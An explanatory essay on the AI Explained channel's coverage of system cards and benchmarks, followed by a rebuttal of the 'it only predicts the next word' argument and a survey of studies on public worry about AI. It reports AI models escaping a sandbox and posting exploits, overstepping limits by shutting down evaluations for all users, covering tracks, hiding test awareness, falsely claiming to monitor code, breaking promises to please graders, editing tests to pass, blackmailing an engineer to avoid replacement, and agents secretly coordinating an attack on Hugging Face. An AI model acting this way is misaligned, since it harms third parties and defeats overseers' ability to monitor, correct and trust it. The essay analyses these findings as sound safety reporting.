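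Philip's main source is the system card. He advertised his April 2026 video on Claude Mythos Preview as "old-school, no AI summary", and in June he said he had spent all day reading the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 video lasts 34 minutes, or about six seconds per page, so he has to choose which parts of the card to cover.

He also looks for caveats to what companies claim. Summify's *Claude Mythos* gives an example from the April video. Anthropic's technical staff said Mythos made them about four times as productive at coding. Philip added the company's own estimate that productivity would have to rise about fortyfold to double the speed of AI progress, because research also needs computing power. Suppose the two are related by a simple power law:

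speed of progress = productivity^*a*

For a fortyfold gain to double the speed, *a* has to be about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by only about 30 percent.

According to its description, the show is "hype-free". The videos fit that label better than their titles, one of which includes the phrase "Beast Mode ARC-AGI-3".

### SimpleBench and the shrinking gap

Philip also runs private tests on new models. The best known is SimpleBench, his test of everyday reasoning. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Philip keeps most of the questions secret so that models can't memorize the answers.

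The questions contain details that can lead a model into the wrong kind of reasoning. In an invented example in the same style, Ana puts five grapes on a plate, turns the plate upside down to read the maker's name, and carries it upstairs. The model is then asked how many grapes are on the plate. A model that treats this as arithmetic answers five, although the grapes would have fallen off. Freethink described failures like this in 2024, along with questions about how long things take and how people behave in ordinary social situations.

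Philip wrote on an early version of the *Simple Bench* website that English speakers could score over 90 percent, while the best models scored less than 50. His team gave some of the questions to nine people, who averaged 83.7 percent. Guessing would score about 16.7 percent, and the last column of the table shows how much of the gap between guessing and the human average each model closed.

| Model | When | Score | Share of the gap closed |
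|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.6% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% | 97% |

Fable's score was still the best on SimpleBench's own page in November 2026. It is 1.8 points below the human average, which amounts to about four questions. A rough formula for the uncertainty in a score *p* on *n* questions is:

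standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For Fable this comes to about 2.6 points, and the average from nine people is also uncertain. The test can no longer show that people are better than the best model, but its page is still subtitled "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

The scores may also overstate the models' ability. In his February video on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Philip reported that models score 15 to 20 points lower without multiple-choice options, because the options can reveal that a question is a trick. He still thought there might be no written test left on which an average person would clearly beat the best models, according to Video Highlight's *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks*. SimpleBench without the options could be such a test, although people might do worse on that version too.

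In 2024, SimpleBench gave viewers a memorable reason to think that AI lacked common sense. Philip deserves credit for reporting each new record as that reason weakened. But the test, like Chollet's measure of intelligence, is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In May 2026, Anthropic's four most recent Opus models scored only in the low to mid 60s, behind the Chinese model Qwen 3.7 Max, though they were among the best at writing software.

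### Four releases in early 2026

Philip's chapter lists show how much time he gives to safety findings.

| Video | Developer's card | Length of video | Chapter on alignment or the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 20 | 9 pages | 19 minutes | 1 min 7 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 8 | 244 pages | 28 minutes | 5 min 3 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 17 | 232 pages | 20 minutes | none |
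| Claude Opus 4.8, May 29 | 244 pages | 23 minutes | 3 min 12 s |

The Gemini video is mainly about why benchmark scores mislead. Philip explains that developers now spend most of their computing power on post-training, often aimed at particular subjects, so a model can be very good at one kind of task and mediocre at another. He also cites Melanie Mitchell's point that a model's accuracy on the ARC puzzles can change when the colors are encoded differently.

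His caveat about made-up answers is the most useful part for someone who relies on chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, +30, on a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. But when it didn't get a question right, it made up an answer about half the time instead of declining. Together, these figures imply that out of 100 questions it got about 53 right and 23 wrong, and declined the rest. Summify's *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks* gives lower rates of made-up answers for two rivals, 38 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34 percent for GLM 5.

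Philip spent just over a minute on Google's card, which was nine pages long and contained little for him to report. He said that Deep Think, a mode in which the model works longer on a problem, seemed no more capable than the standard mode in Google's tests, and that the model did very well at a machine learning research task.

### What the Mythos video passed on

The Mythos card contained much more to report. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave selected companies early access so they could fix their software first. Before he got to alignment, Philip spent about seven minutes on hacking and the decision to withhold the model.

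Philip described a test in which a researcher told the model to break out of a sandbox, a computer closed off from the internet, and send a message. The model got online through a chain of exploits and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of the exploit on obscure public websites. He made clear that the model had not broken out of Anthropic's systems altogether. According to a footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the sandbox was a separate machine from the one that held the model's weights.

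He also relayed the finding that Mythos cooperated with misuse much less than earlier models, with one exception. When testers wrote the start of a conversation to make it look as if the model had already agreed to help, Mythos was more than twice as likely as Opus to continue.

Another finding was that, because of a training mistake, the code that gives out rewards could see the model's written reasoning during 8 percent of the reinforcement learning. If training penalizes bad thoughts, a model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Philip explained this danger, which many viewers would not have noticed on their own.

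He reported, too, that the model considered the possibility of being in a test in 29 percent of transcripts, and that it behaved worse when researchers suppressed this awareness. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Then

misbehavior measured = (1 − share of tests recognized) × misbehavior in real use

If the model recognized 29 percent of tests, a true rate of 1 percent would be measured as 0.71 percent, which is a tolerable error. But the same true rate would be measured as only 0.01 percent if the model recognized 99 percent of tests.

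Summify's account of the video and Video Highlight's *Claude Mythos* both omit several findings, so Philip probably skipped them or mentioned them only briefly. In one, a researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos to stop a single evaluation, and it took down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Both accounts also omit an improvement reported in *Overview*, a guide to the card: destructive actions had fallen to 0.8 percent, from 25 percent two generations earlier. *Overview* also sets out Anthropic's argument that its best-behaved model posed its greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. That argument would have helped viewers make sense of a card that reported both improvements and alarming incidents.

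Philip mentioned the 24-hour safety review that Mythos went through before Anthropic's staff could use it widely. The most important omission is that the most concerning behavior emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out.

A little arithmetic shows why short reviews miss things. Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos*, highlights cases in which the model covered its tracks, at a rate below 0.001 percent. Anthropic's main behavioral audit had 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a*, another guide to the card. If those sessions resembled ordinary use, the chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 sessions would be

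1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2300 ≈ 2.3 percent

A million sessions of real use would contain about ten cases.

Much of the safety material reached at least one viewer, whose notes, published as *Claude Mythos*, list ten main points from the video. Seven are about hacking, the sandbox, deception, test awareness or the training mistake, and only one is about benchmark scores.

### Two Opus models, six weeks apart

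Nine days after the Mythos video, Philip covered Claude Opus 4.7. Users had been complaining for weeks that the previous Opus had got worse, and Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The video's chapters cover the complaints, benchmarks, Anthropic's shortage of computing power and what only Mythos could do. Philip spent more than three and a half minutes on the rivalry between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. No chapter is about alignment, although he linked to the 232-page system card.

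In the May video on Opus 4.8, AI Explained reported that training Opus 4.7 in business skills had contributed to dishonesty, according to *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a study guide to the video. Anthropic changed the training, and Opus 4.8 then made less money in a simulated vending machine business and fell for more scams. Philip presented this as a case where better alignment reduced some of the model's abilities.

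Anthropic had advertised Opus 4.8 as more honest. Philip replied that a model can be more honest than others without being honest. In his example, from page 32 of the card, Claude claimed to be monitoring some proposed code changes when it wasn't, breaking a rule about this that it had written in its own memory files.

The main worry in the video is that Opus 4.8 could often tell tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could distinguish real from synthetic data with 79 percent accuracy. In about 5 percent of sampled episodes, it recognized that it was being graded but didn't mention this even in its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers could detect this only by examining the network's internal activity, and thought 5 percent might be too low. Philip compared the problem to giving a psychopath an ethics questionnaire.

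He balanced this with a more reassuring experiment. Researchers asked models to use a variable called Foo in 1 percent of coding tasks, and none could do it reliably, not even Mythos. A model that could misbehave at a chosen low rate would be hard to catch, since 100 tests would miss a 1 percent behavior about 37 percent of the time.

### What the release schedule leaves out

AI Explained gives regular viewers evidence about AI risk with dates and numbers, which someone who thinks fear of AI rests on science fiction would find hard to dismiss. Viewers heard in April that a model often suspected it was being tested, in May that a newer model sometimes suspected this without saying so, and in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Summify's *GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried* shows Philip concluding that people increasingly have to trust AI companies without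 being able to verify what their models are doing.

The evidence can also go out of date quickly. In a June video, Philip criticized hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that could, without telling users, worsen its answers for people trying to build advanced AI. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that users would know, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but the June video still describes the old policy.

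Philip's coverage also depends on what the companies publish. Anthropic published 244 pages on Mythos and Google published nine on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so he had far more alarming material about Claude than about Gemini. Anthropic may simply have looked harder or disclosed more, but a viewer could easily conclude that Claude models are more dangerous. Philip partly corrected that impression in the Opus 4.8 video by reporting that Claude's misalignment scores were much better than those of Gemini and Grok.

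He is also skeptical of Anthropic's account of its own caution. In the same video he noted that the company's safety concerns about releasing Mythos-class models seemed to have eased just as it obtained a lot more computing power. The April video on GPT-5.5 has a nearly six-minute chapter called "Mythos Marketing".

AI Explained gives less time to questions that take years to follow, such as whether companies keep their promises, and a new model can push these aside within a week. In February, a 14-minute video about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon covered the company's decision to drop a central safety pledge only in the last few minutes. Philip does sometimes go deeper, as in June 2025, when he spent 26 minutes on Anthropic's own blackmail experiments, including whether the models really wanted anything and whether they realized the scenario was fake.

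Philip wrote more worried titles in the fall of 2026. In Summify's partial list, one of 16 titles from mid-November 2025 to mid-June 2026 is clearly about danger, compared with six of the eight from late August to November 10. But in four of those six, he attributes the worry to AI companies or their leaders, as in *AI Labs Warn Race Makes Breach ‘Inevitable’*. The change may reflect the companies' shift in mood as much as his own judgment.

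Some of his partners have an interest in AI safety. The notes collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Explained Official Podcast* list Storyblocks, a stock footage company, as the sponsor of the blackmail video. They also link to Gray Swan, which tests AI security, and to Weights & Biases, with the latter link labeled as sponsorship for SimpleBench. The notes to AI Explained's *Gemini Exponential, Demis Hassabis' ‘Proto-AGI’ coming, but …* have a tracked link to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. These connections could incline him to take risk seriously, while his app for comparing models does better when people are excited about new ones. He also had early access to Claude 4 in 2025, and a reviewer might want to keep such access.

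Other reviewers cover releases differently. The host of How I AI also had early access to Claude Fable 5, and Lenny's Newsletter's *Claude Fable 5 review* concentrates on how the model performs at real work, treating the safety filters as one more feature to understand. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* is closer to a safety explainer and covers 303 pages of Anthropic's documents in 21 minutes. One commenter asked whether Anthropic would repair the faulty training of Mythos, since the company would probably use that model to help train later ones, but no one could have answered that from the card on the day it came out.

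## Is "it only predicts the next word" a reason to dismiss AI risk?

Viewers of AI Explained hear every few weeks about models that cheat, suspect they are being tested or escape a sandbox. Someone can accept these reports and still not worry because they think a language model only predicts the next word. Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University who also writes books about work and concentration, makes an unusually careful version of this argument. In autumn 2025, he spent most of an episode of his podcast, Deep Questions, responding to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

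### Newport's argument

Newport, in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, explains with hand-drawn diagrams how developers train a language model, then argues roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a language model for guessing the next word of an existing text, and for nothing else.
2. Guessing words is therefore all the trained model does. It has no intentions and no plans.
3. An AI agent is such a model plus a "control program" that sends it text and acts on the replies. People write this program in ordinary code, and it has no intentions either.
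4. A system without intentions can be unpredictable, but it can't be trying to escape or take over.
5. A model that guesses human text can't write something far beyond what humans have written, such as the code for an AI smarter than any person could build.

He concludes that superintelligence began as a thought experiment and that the people who worry about it have forgotten this. He compares them to a bioethicist who spends twenty years designing fences for cloned dinosaurs.

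Newport concedes that a large enough model learns to add in order to guess what follows "two plus three equals". He also agrees that nobody knows how a model picks its words, and that an unpredictable agent with access to tools can do damage. He compares such an agent to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back, which may well destroy a television without meaning to.

The online teacher Andrew Ng reaches a similar conclusion. In a lesson for nontechnical learners, he asks whether AI could kill everyone and says he doesn't see how. He doesn't base this on word prediction, so his reasons need a separate answer.

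### Planning one word at a time

In pre-training, developers score a model on its guesses, but the score doesn't determine how the model arrives at them. In Newport's own example, nobody rewarded the model for adding, but it learned to add because that improved its guesses. Planning might improve them too, so the scoring rule doesn't show whether a model plans.

Nor can the fact that words come out one at a time. The probability of any text is a product of next-word probabilities:

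*p*(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula holds for every source of text, including a novelist who works out the last chapter before writing the first.

Looking ahead can even be necessary for a good guess. Suppose the next line of a poem will end in *rabbit* with probability 0.6 and in *habit* with probability 0.4. Lines that end in *rabbit* open with *His hunger* half the time, and lines that end in *habit* do so a tenth of the time. The right probability for that opening is

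0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

A model that hadn't considered how the line might end would have trouble getting this number right.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude plans ahead when it writes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they found words that rhyme with "grab it" in the network's activity at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed *rabbit* at the line break, Claude wrote a line that ended in *habit*, which showed that the early activity was shaping the line.

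Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that such planning is "probably happening all over the place", though the experiment did not measure how common it is. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a news item from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, also reported the finding and noted that the methods capture only part of what happens inside a model.

Planning a line of verse is much simpler than planning a week's work. Newport also points out that a model's weights stay fixed while it runs and that it keeps no memory of its own between calls. Both points are fair, but the control program gives the model the text so far at each call. So a model can write down a plan and follow it thousands of words later, as someone with no short-term memory might use a notebook.

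Fixed weights don't rule out pursuing a goal, either. A chess program's code doesn't change during a game, but it still plays to win. "Goal" here means only that the program keeps choosing moves that lead to the same result, and finds others when its opponent blocks them. This meaning is enough for arguments about losing control of AI.

### The agent around the model

Newport is right to separate the model from the control program, which developers usually call a harness. People write the harness, and it usually contains nothing mysterious, but the goal doesn't have to be in its code because someone can type it in. The harness sends the model the goal and a description of the situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, reports the result and prompts it for the next step. Together they can keep working toward the goal even if neither wants anything.

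One of Yudkowsky's examples was a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The agent was supposed to break into a server and read a file, but the testers had forgotten to turn the server on. The agent found a way to start it from outside and retrieve the file. Newport thinks that many web pages describe this workaround and that the model was continuing a text like them. He may well be right about where the idea came from, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the risk, because the model still produced the idea when it would help with the task, and the agent got the file.

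Newport gives a similar account of the Anthropic test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. He says the researchers wrote an affair and a threat of replacement into the scenario, and the model finished the story in the obvious way. He has a point that a contrived story is weak evidence of what a model would do in ordinary use. But an agent with a working email account could finish the same story by sending a real blackmail email.

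### What lessons based on GPT-3 leave out

The next-word argument fits GPT-3, the model whose parameters Grant Sanderson counts, quite well. OpenAI trained the original version only to predict text. Developers now follow pre-training with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which they try to increase a different quantity:

expected reward = Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*)

Here *y* is a complete answer, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model produces it, and *R*(*y*) is the grader's score. No existing text supplies the correct next word. The model still assigns a probability to each token, but that probability is no longer an estimate of how likely a human writer would be to use that token.

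Newport mentions post-training, which he calls tuning. He says developers show the model sample answers and nudge it toward the good ones and away from the bad. That describes the first ChatGPT better than it describes the models of 2025, and he still calls the tuned model a word guesser.

A simplified example shows how far rewards can move a model from what it learned by predicting text. Suppose its task is to make a faulty program pass some tests. At first, it tries to repair the program in 99 percent of attempts, which works 30 percent of the time. In the other 1 percent, it cheats by editing the tests, which always works. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each approach by its success rate and then rescales, the odds of cheating grow each round by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Over four rounds, the share of attempts in which the model cheats rises from 1 percent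 to about 3, 10, 27 and then 55 percent. Cheating becomes its usual approach even if it was rare in the text the model learned from.

Reinforcement learning also undermines the claim that a model can't go beyond its training text. If a program can check the answers, a model can learn from its own attempts without a human example of each success. In 2025 Newport supported the claim with signs that progress was stalling, such as falling traffic to tools that write software from a plain description. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it, since no training text contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

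### Pleasing the grader

Training with rewards creates a problem that a pure text predictor doesn't have. A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader will reward, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. Their study of OpenAI's o3, which Machine Learning Street Talk also covered, used four versions from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while another's said the reverse.

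They needed the conflict. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and would then use double quotation marks to please the users. With the two opposed, the researchers could measure whose preference won:

gap = logit(*r*₁) − logit(*r*₂), where logit(*r*) = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))

The rate *r*₁ is how often the model uses double quotation marks when it has learned that the grader likes them, and *r*₂ is how often it does so when it has learned that the grader doesn't. A positive gap (*r*₁ − *r*₂) means the model follows the grader's preference.

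Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional European laws on coding style. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in all three matchups. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task.

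| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version kept its word when it expected honesty to score well, but rarely otherwise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

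These findings come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. Developers would normally also give a model safety training before releasing it. The researchers had to adjust their invented documents many times before the method worked reliably, so someone who tries it on another model and finds nothing won't know whether the cause is the model or the documents.

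Even so, the result is hard to explain if a model only continues text. The early and late versions shared the same pre-training, and the researchers gave them the same documents. The late version had gone through more reinforcement learning, during which the grader gained influence over the model's behavior.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with agents working on other tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although nobody had told them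 to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Most of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as any other.

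METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had quickly found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had got them, and they acted on that. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Newport wrote about the incident on July 27, a month before METR and OpenAI published these details. He argued, as before, that a language model only generates tokens, that the harness had "dutifully" carried out a quirky but rational plan, and that the idea of malicious intent was nonsensical. He said such a test requires breaking into servers, and he blamed OpenAI for being careless about where its agents could go.

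He was right about the carelessness. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also supports his emphasis on the program around the model. When OpenAI later ran models in ChatGPT's normal harness and with its normal instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold.

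But a system shouldn't be able to form a "rational plan" if the next-word argument is right, and the later reports make the comparison with the golden retriever hard to defend. A dog with a weed whacker does damage without a goal. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90 percent soon joined the attack, and they worked on it for days. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Nobody had written any of this into the harness. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, then continued.

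In a 2026 episode of *AI Reality Check* on whether language models can scheme, Newport described them as finishing stories and as too unreliable to act on their own except in tightly constrained settings such as coding. The agents at OpenAI were using coding tools in a setting that was supposed to be tightly constrained. They may have been continuing a story about hackers, but Hugging Face still had to replace stolen credentials.

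Training seems to have contributed. OpenAI reports that in one earlier exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack. Willison had already suspected that reinforcement learning was central to what went wrong. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, since nothing had rewarded the behavior before an agent first tried it. OpenAI thinks the forbidden messages began as a side effect of training models to work in teams.

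METR's findings have limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They could not run experiments on the main model. They had over a thousand very long transcripts and left most of the reading to AI.

### Fears that the mechanism does answer

Knowing how a language model works should remove some worries. A model does no computing between calls, so it can't resent its owner while idle. Its weights don't change during a conversation, and its statement that it loves or hates you is weak evidence of any feeling. A companion app seems to remember someone because software has saved some text and added it to the model's input. Newport helps frightened listeners when he explains this.

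The same goes for the idea that the agents in July rebelled. Scientific American reported that experts objected to the word "rogue" because the system had pursued its assigned objective much too far and hadn't turned against anyone. METR likewise found that when agents tampered with records of their own actions, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

A lack of malice doesn't make an AI system safe. In a clip Newport plays in his episode, Yudkowsky compares such a system to builders who destroy an anthill because they want a skyscraper. A reader made the same point in the comments under Newport's article, writing that a capable system can be extremely dangerous without malicious intent.

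### If the next-word argument fails

Rejecting an argument for safety doesn't amount to an argument for doom. In terms of odds:

odds of catastrophe after hearing an argument = odds before × strength of the argument

A worthless argument has a strength of 1, so it should leave the risk estimate unchanged. Suppose someone would put the risk at 2 percent on other grounds, but lowers it to 0.2 percent because of the next-word argument. If they give up that argument, they should return to 2 percent, not jump to 50 percent.

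The July attack fell well short of a catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy their weights to other machines. They therefore kept running on OpenAI's computers. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI could still identify the model and cut off its access, and that a model nobody could find or shut down would be a different and harder problem. To get from this incident to human extinction, an AI would have to reach that point, stay hidden or defend itself, and pursue something people couldn't survive. The attack doesn't show how likely those steps are. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, nevertheless calls it a major warning shot in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, and says it might be the last one we get.

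That leaves Ng's reasons for not worrying. He says he asked some of the smartest people he knows in AI how it could lead to human extinction, and found their answers too vague to assess. Some feared that a bad actor would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others feared that AI would wipe people out by accident, as people have done to other species. He is right that nobody can prove these things will never happen, and that this alone is no reason to expect them.

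He also argues that humanity has long controlled things more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states. That record is mixed, and it depends on the fact that corporations and armies consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. The same may not be true of AI.

He also offers the reassurance that RLHF is making models less biased and less willing to give out harmful information, and it has done both. But the experiments with o3 suggest that a model can behave well because it expects to be graded, and RLHF can't easily distinguish that from good behavior that would continue without a grader.

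Ng's best comparison is with airplanes. Early ones killed many people, engineers learned from the crashes, and passengers now board without fear, although no pilot fully controls the wind. OpenAI followed this pattern after the break-in by shutting down the model responsible and tightening its safeguards. Learning from accidents works as long as they are survivable and investigators can find out what went wrong. To investigate the break-in, METR used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyze roughly a week of activity, and most of that analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

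## Do technical lessons and a channel's tone change how worried viewers are?

The argument that language models only predict the next word can reassure people even if it is a bad argument. A lesson on how the models work could calm viewers by making them less mysterious, or alarm viewers by showing how little anyone understands of what happens inside them. It could also have little effect if the people who watch a half-hour lesson on attention blocks made up their minds about AI years earlier.

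More than one of these could be true. If a lesson made 30 percent of viewers ten points less worried on a 100-point scale and another 30 percent ten points more worried, the average would stay the same even though most viewers' level of worry had changed.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment or survey on these channels' viewers. Their comments are no substitute, since few viewers write one and those who do probably feel more strongly than the rest. If a tenth of viewers were worried about AI, and 5 percent of them commented compared with 1 percent of everyone else, more than a third of the commenters would be worried. The best available evidence comes from general surveys and from experiments in which people watched a short video or read something about AI.

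### Lessons on how language models work

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a 3Blue1Brown lesson, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. They randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and short account of how models learn from data. One then presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools, and the third as companions.

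Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. The machine video made no clear difference to these ratings, though it should have lowered them if explaining the mechanism removes a sense of mystery. The ratings had little room to fall, because people who had watched nothing gave an average of only 2.44. Most of them apparently didn't believe that language models have minds. Only the companion video changed the ratings, raising them to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else.

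The machine video did make people like language models more. Their overall feelings averaged 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who had watched no video. In a second experiment with 604 people, those who had seen the machine video were slightly less likely to go along with a chatbot's answer when it contradicted itself. They did so 57 percent of the time, compared with an average of 62 percent across all groups. So a short lesson on how language models work may make people both like them more and use them more carefully. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask about extinction or loss of control, and people who like today's chatbots can still fear future ones.

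In another experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model going through training. Afterward, the 141 participants reported higher AI literacy than 133 people in a control group. Researchers often express such differences as an effect size:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. Here *d* was about 0.6, a fairly large effect for a short exercise. Participants' trust in AI also fell by 0.43 points, but it fell by 0.37 points in the control group too, possibly because both groups heard about AI's limitations. Role-playing the training therefore added almost nothing to the fall, so the result is weak evidence that learning about training makes people warier.

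*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested interactive lessons on AI, including one on language models. Participants' ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 after that lesson, though people who got a non-interactive version also improved. People who feel better informed about AI could be either more or less worried about it.

Plain warnings have a clearer effect on trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), the 384 people who received structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions trusted the models less than the 116 who received none (*d* = −0.45). However, they felt no more able to judge when to rely on a model. Andrej Karpathy's warnings about invented biographies probably lower trust too, and his demonstrations may also help viewers decide when to check an answer. Neither effect would show that viewers had become more worried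 about the future of AI.

### Knowing the mechanics and knowing the arguments

Surveys show that people who know more about AI are a little less afraid of it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 1,000 people a 17-question test assembled from questions written by Claude and ChatGPT. They also asked how much people feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or make them lose their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. Fear was 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional correct answer.

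The link between test scores and fear is weak. Scores account for only about 1 percent of the variation in fear, and they may not be what causes it. When Tully and colleagues gave the same test to another group, people who did well on it also tended to do well on history, biology, geography and literature, so those with less fear may simply have had more education. The fear score also combines the idea of AI turning on humanity with milder concerns about human connection.

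The study's main finding was that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, even though they feared it more and thought it less capable. They were also more likely to find it magical and to feel awe. If lessons have the effects these correlations suggest, a good explanation of transformers would reduce both fear and excitement. A channel that inspires awe, as Two Minute Papers does, might make people keener to use AI without making them less afraid of it.

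AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the general public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, along with AI experts' answers to similar questions. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of experts. Fifty-six percent of experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

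The gap should not be credited entirely to knowledge. People who are excited about AI are more likely to go into the field, and those who do well in it have more to gain from AI's success. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that men and people with higher incomes are more optimistic about AI in general. Both groups are probably overrepresented among experts.

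People can also be excited about AI in daily life and still worry that it will cause extinction. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent could truthfully call themselves more excited than concerned.

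In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts separately about machine learning and about ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and experts more familiar with it were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Similarly, 15 percent of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

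The most concerned experts were, however, slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A viewer can learn a great deal about gradient descent from 3Blue1Brown or Karpathy without hearing of instrumental convergence. The survey suggests that such a viewer would resemble the less worried experts, though those experts might have been less worried anyway.

The causation behind Field's correlation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. About 9 percent of respondents worked in safety, and most of them were recruited through a single fellowship. They naturally knew the terms, and they disagreed far more strongly than academics did with the claim that the risks are overstated. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, so the sample may also contain too many people with strong views.

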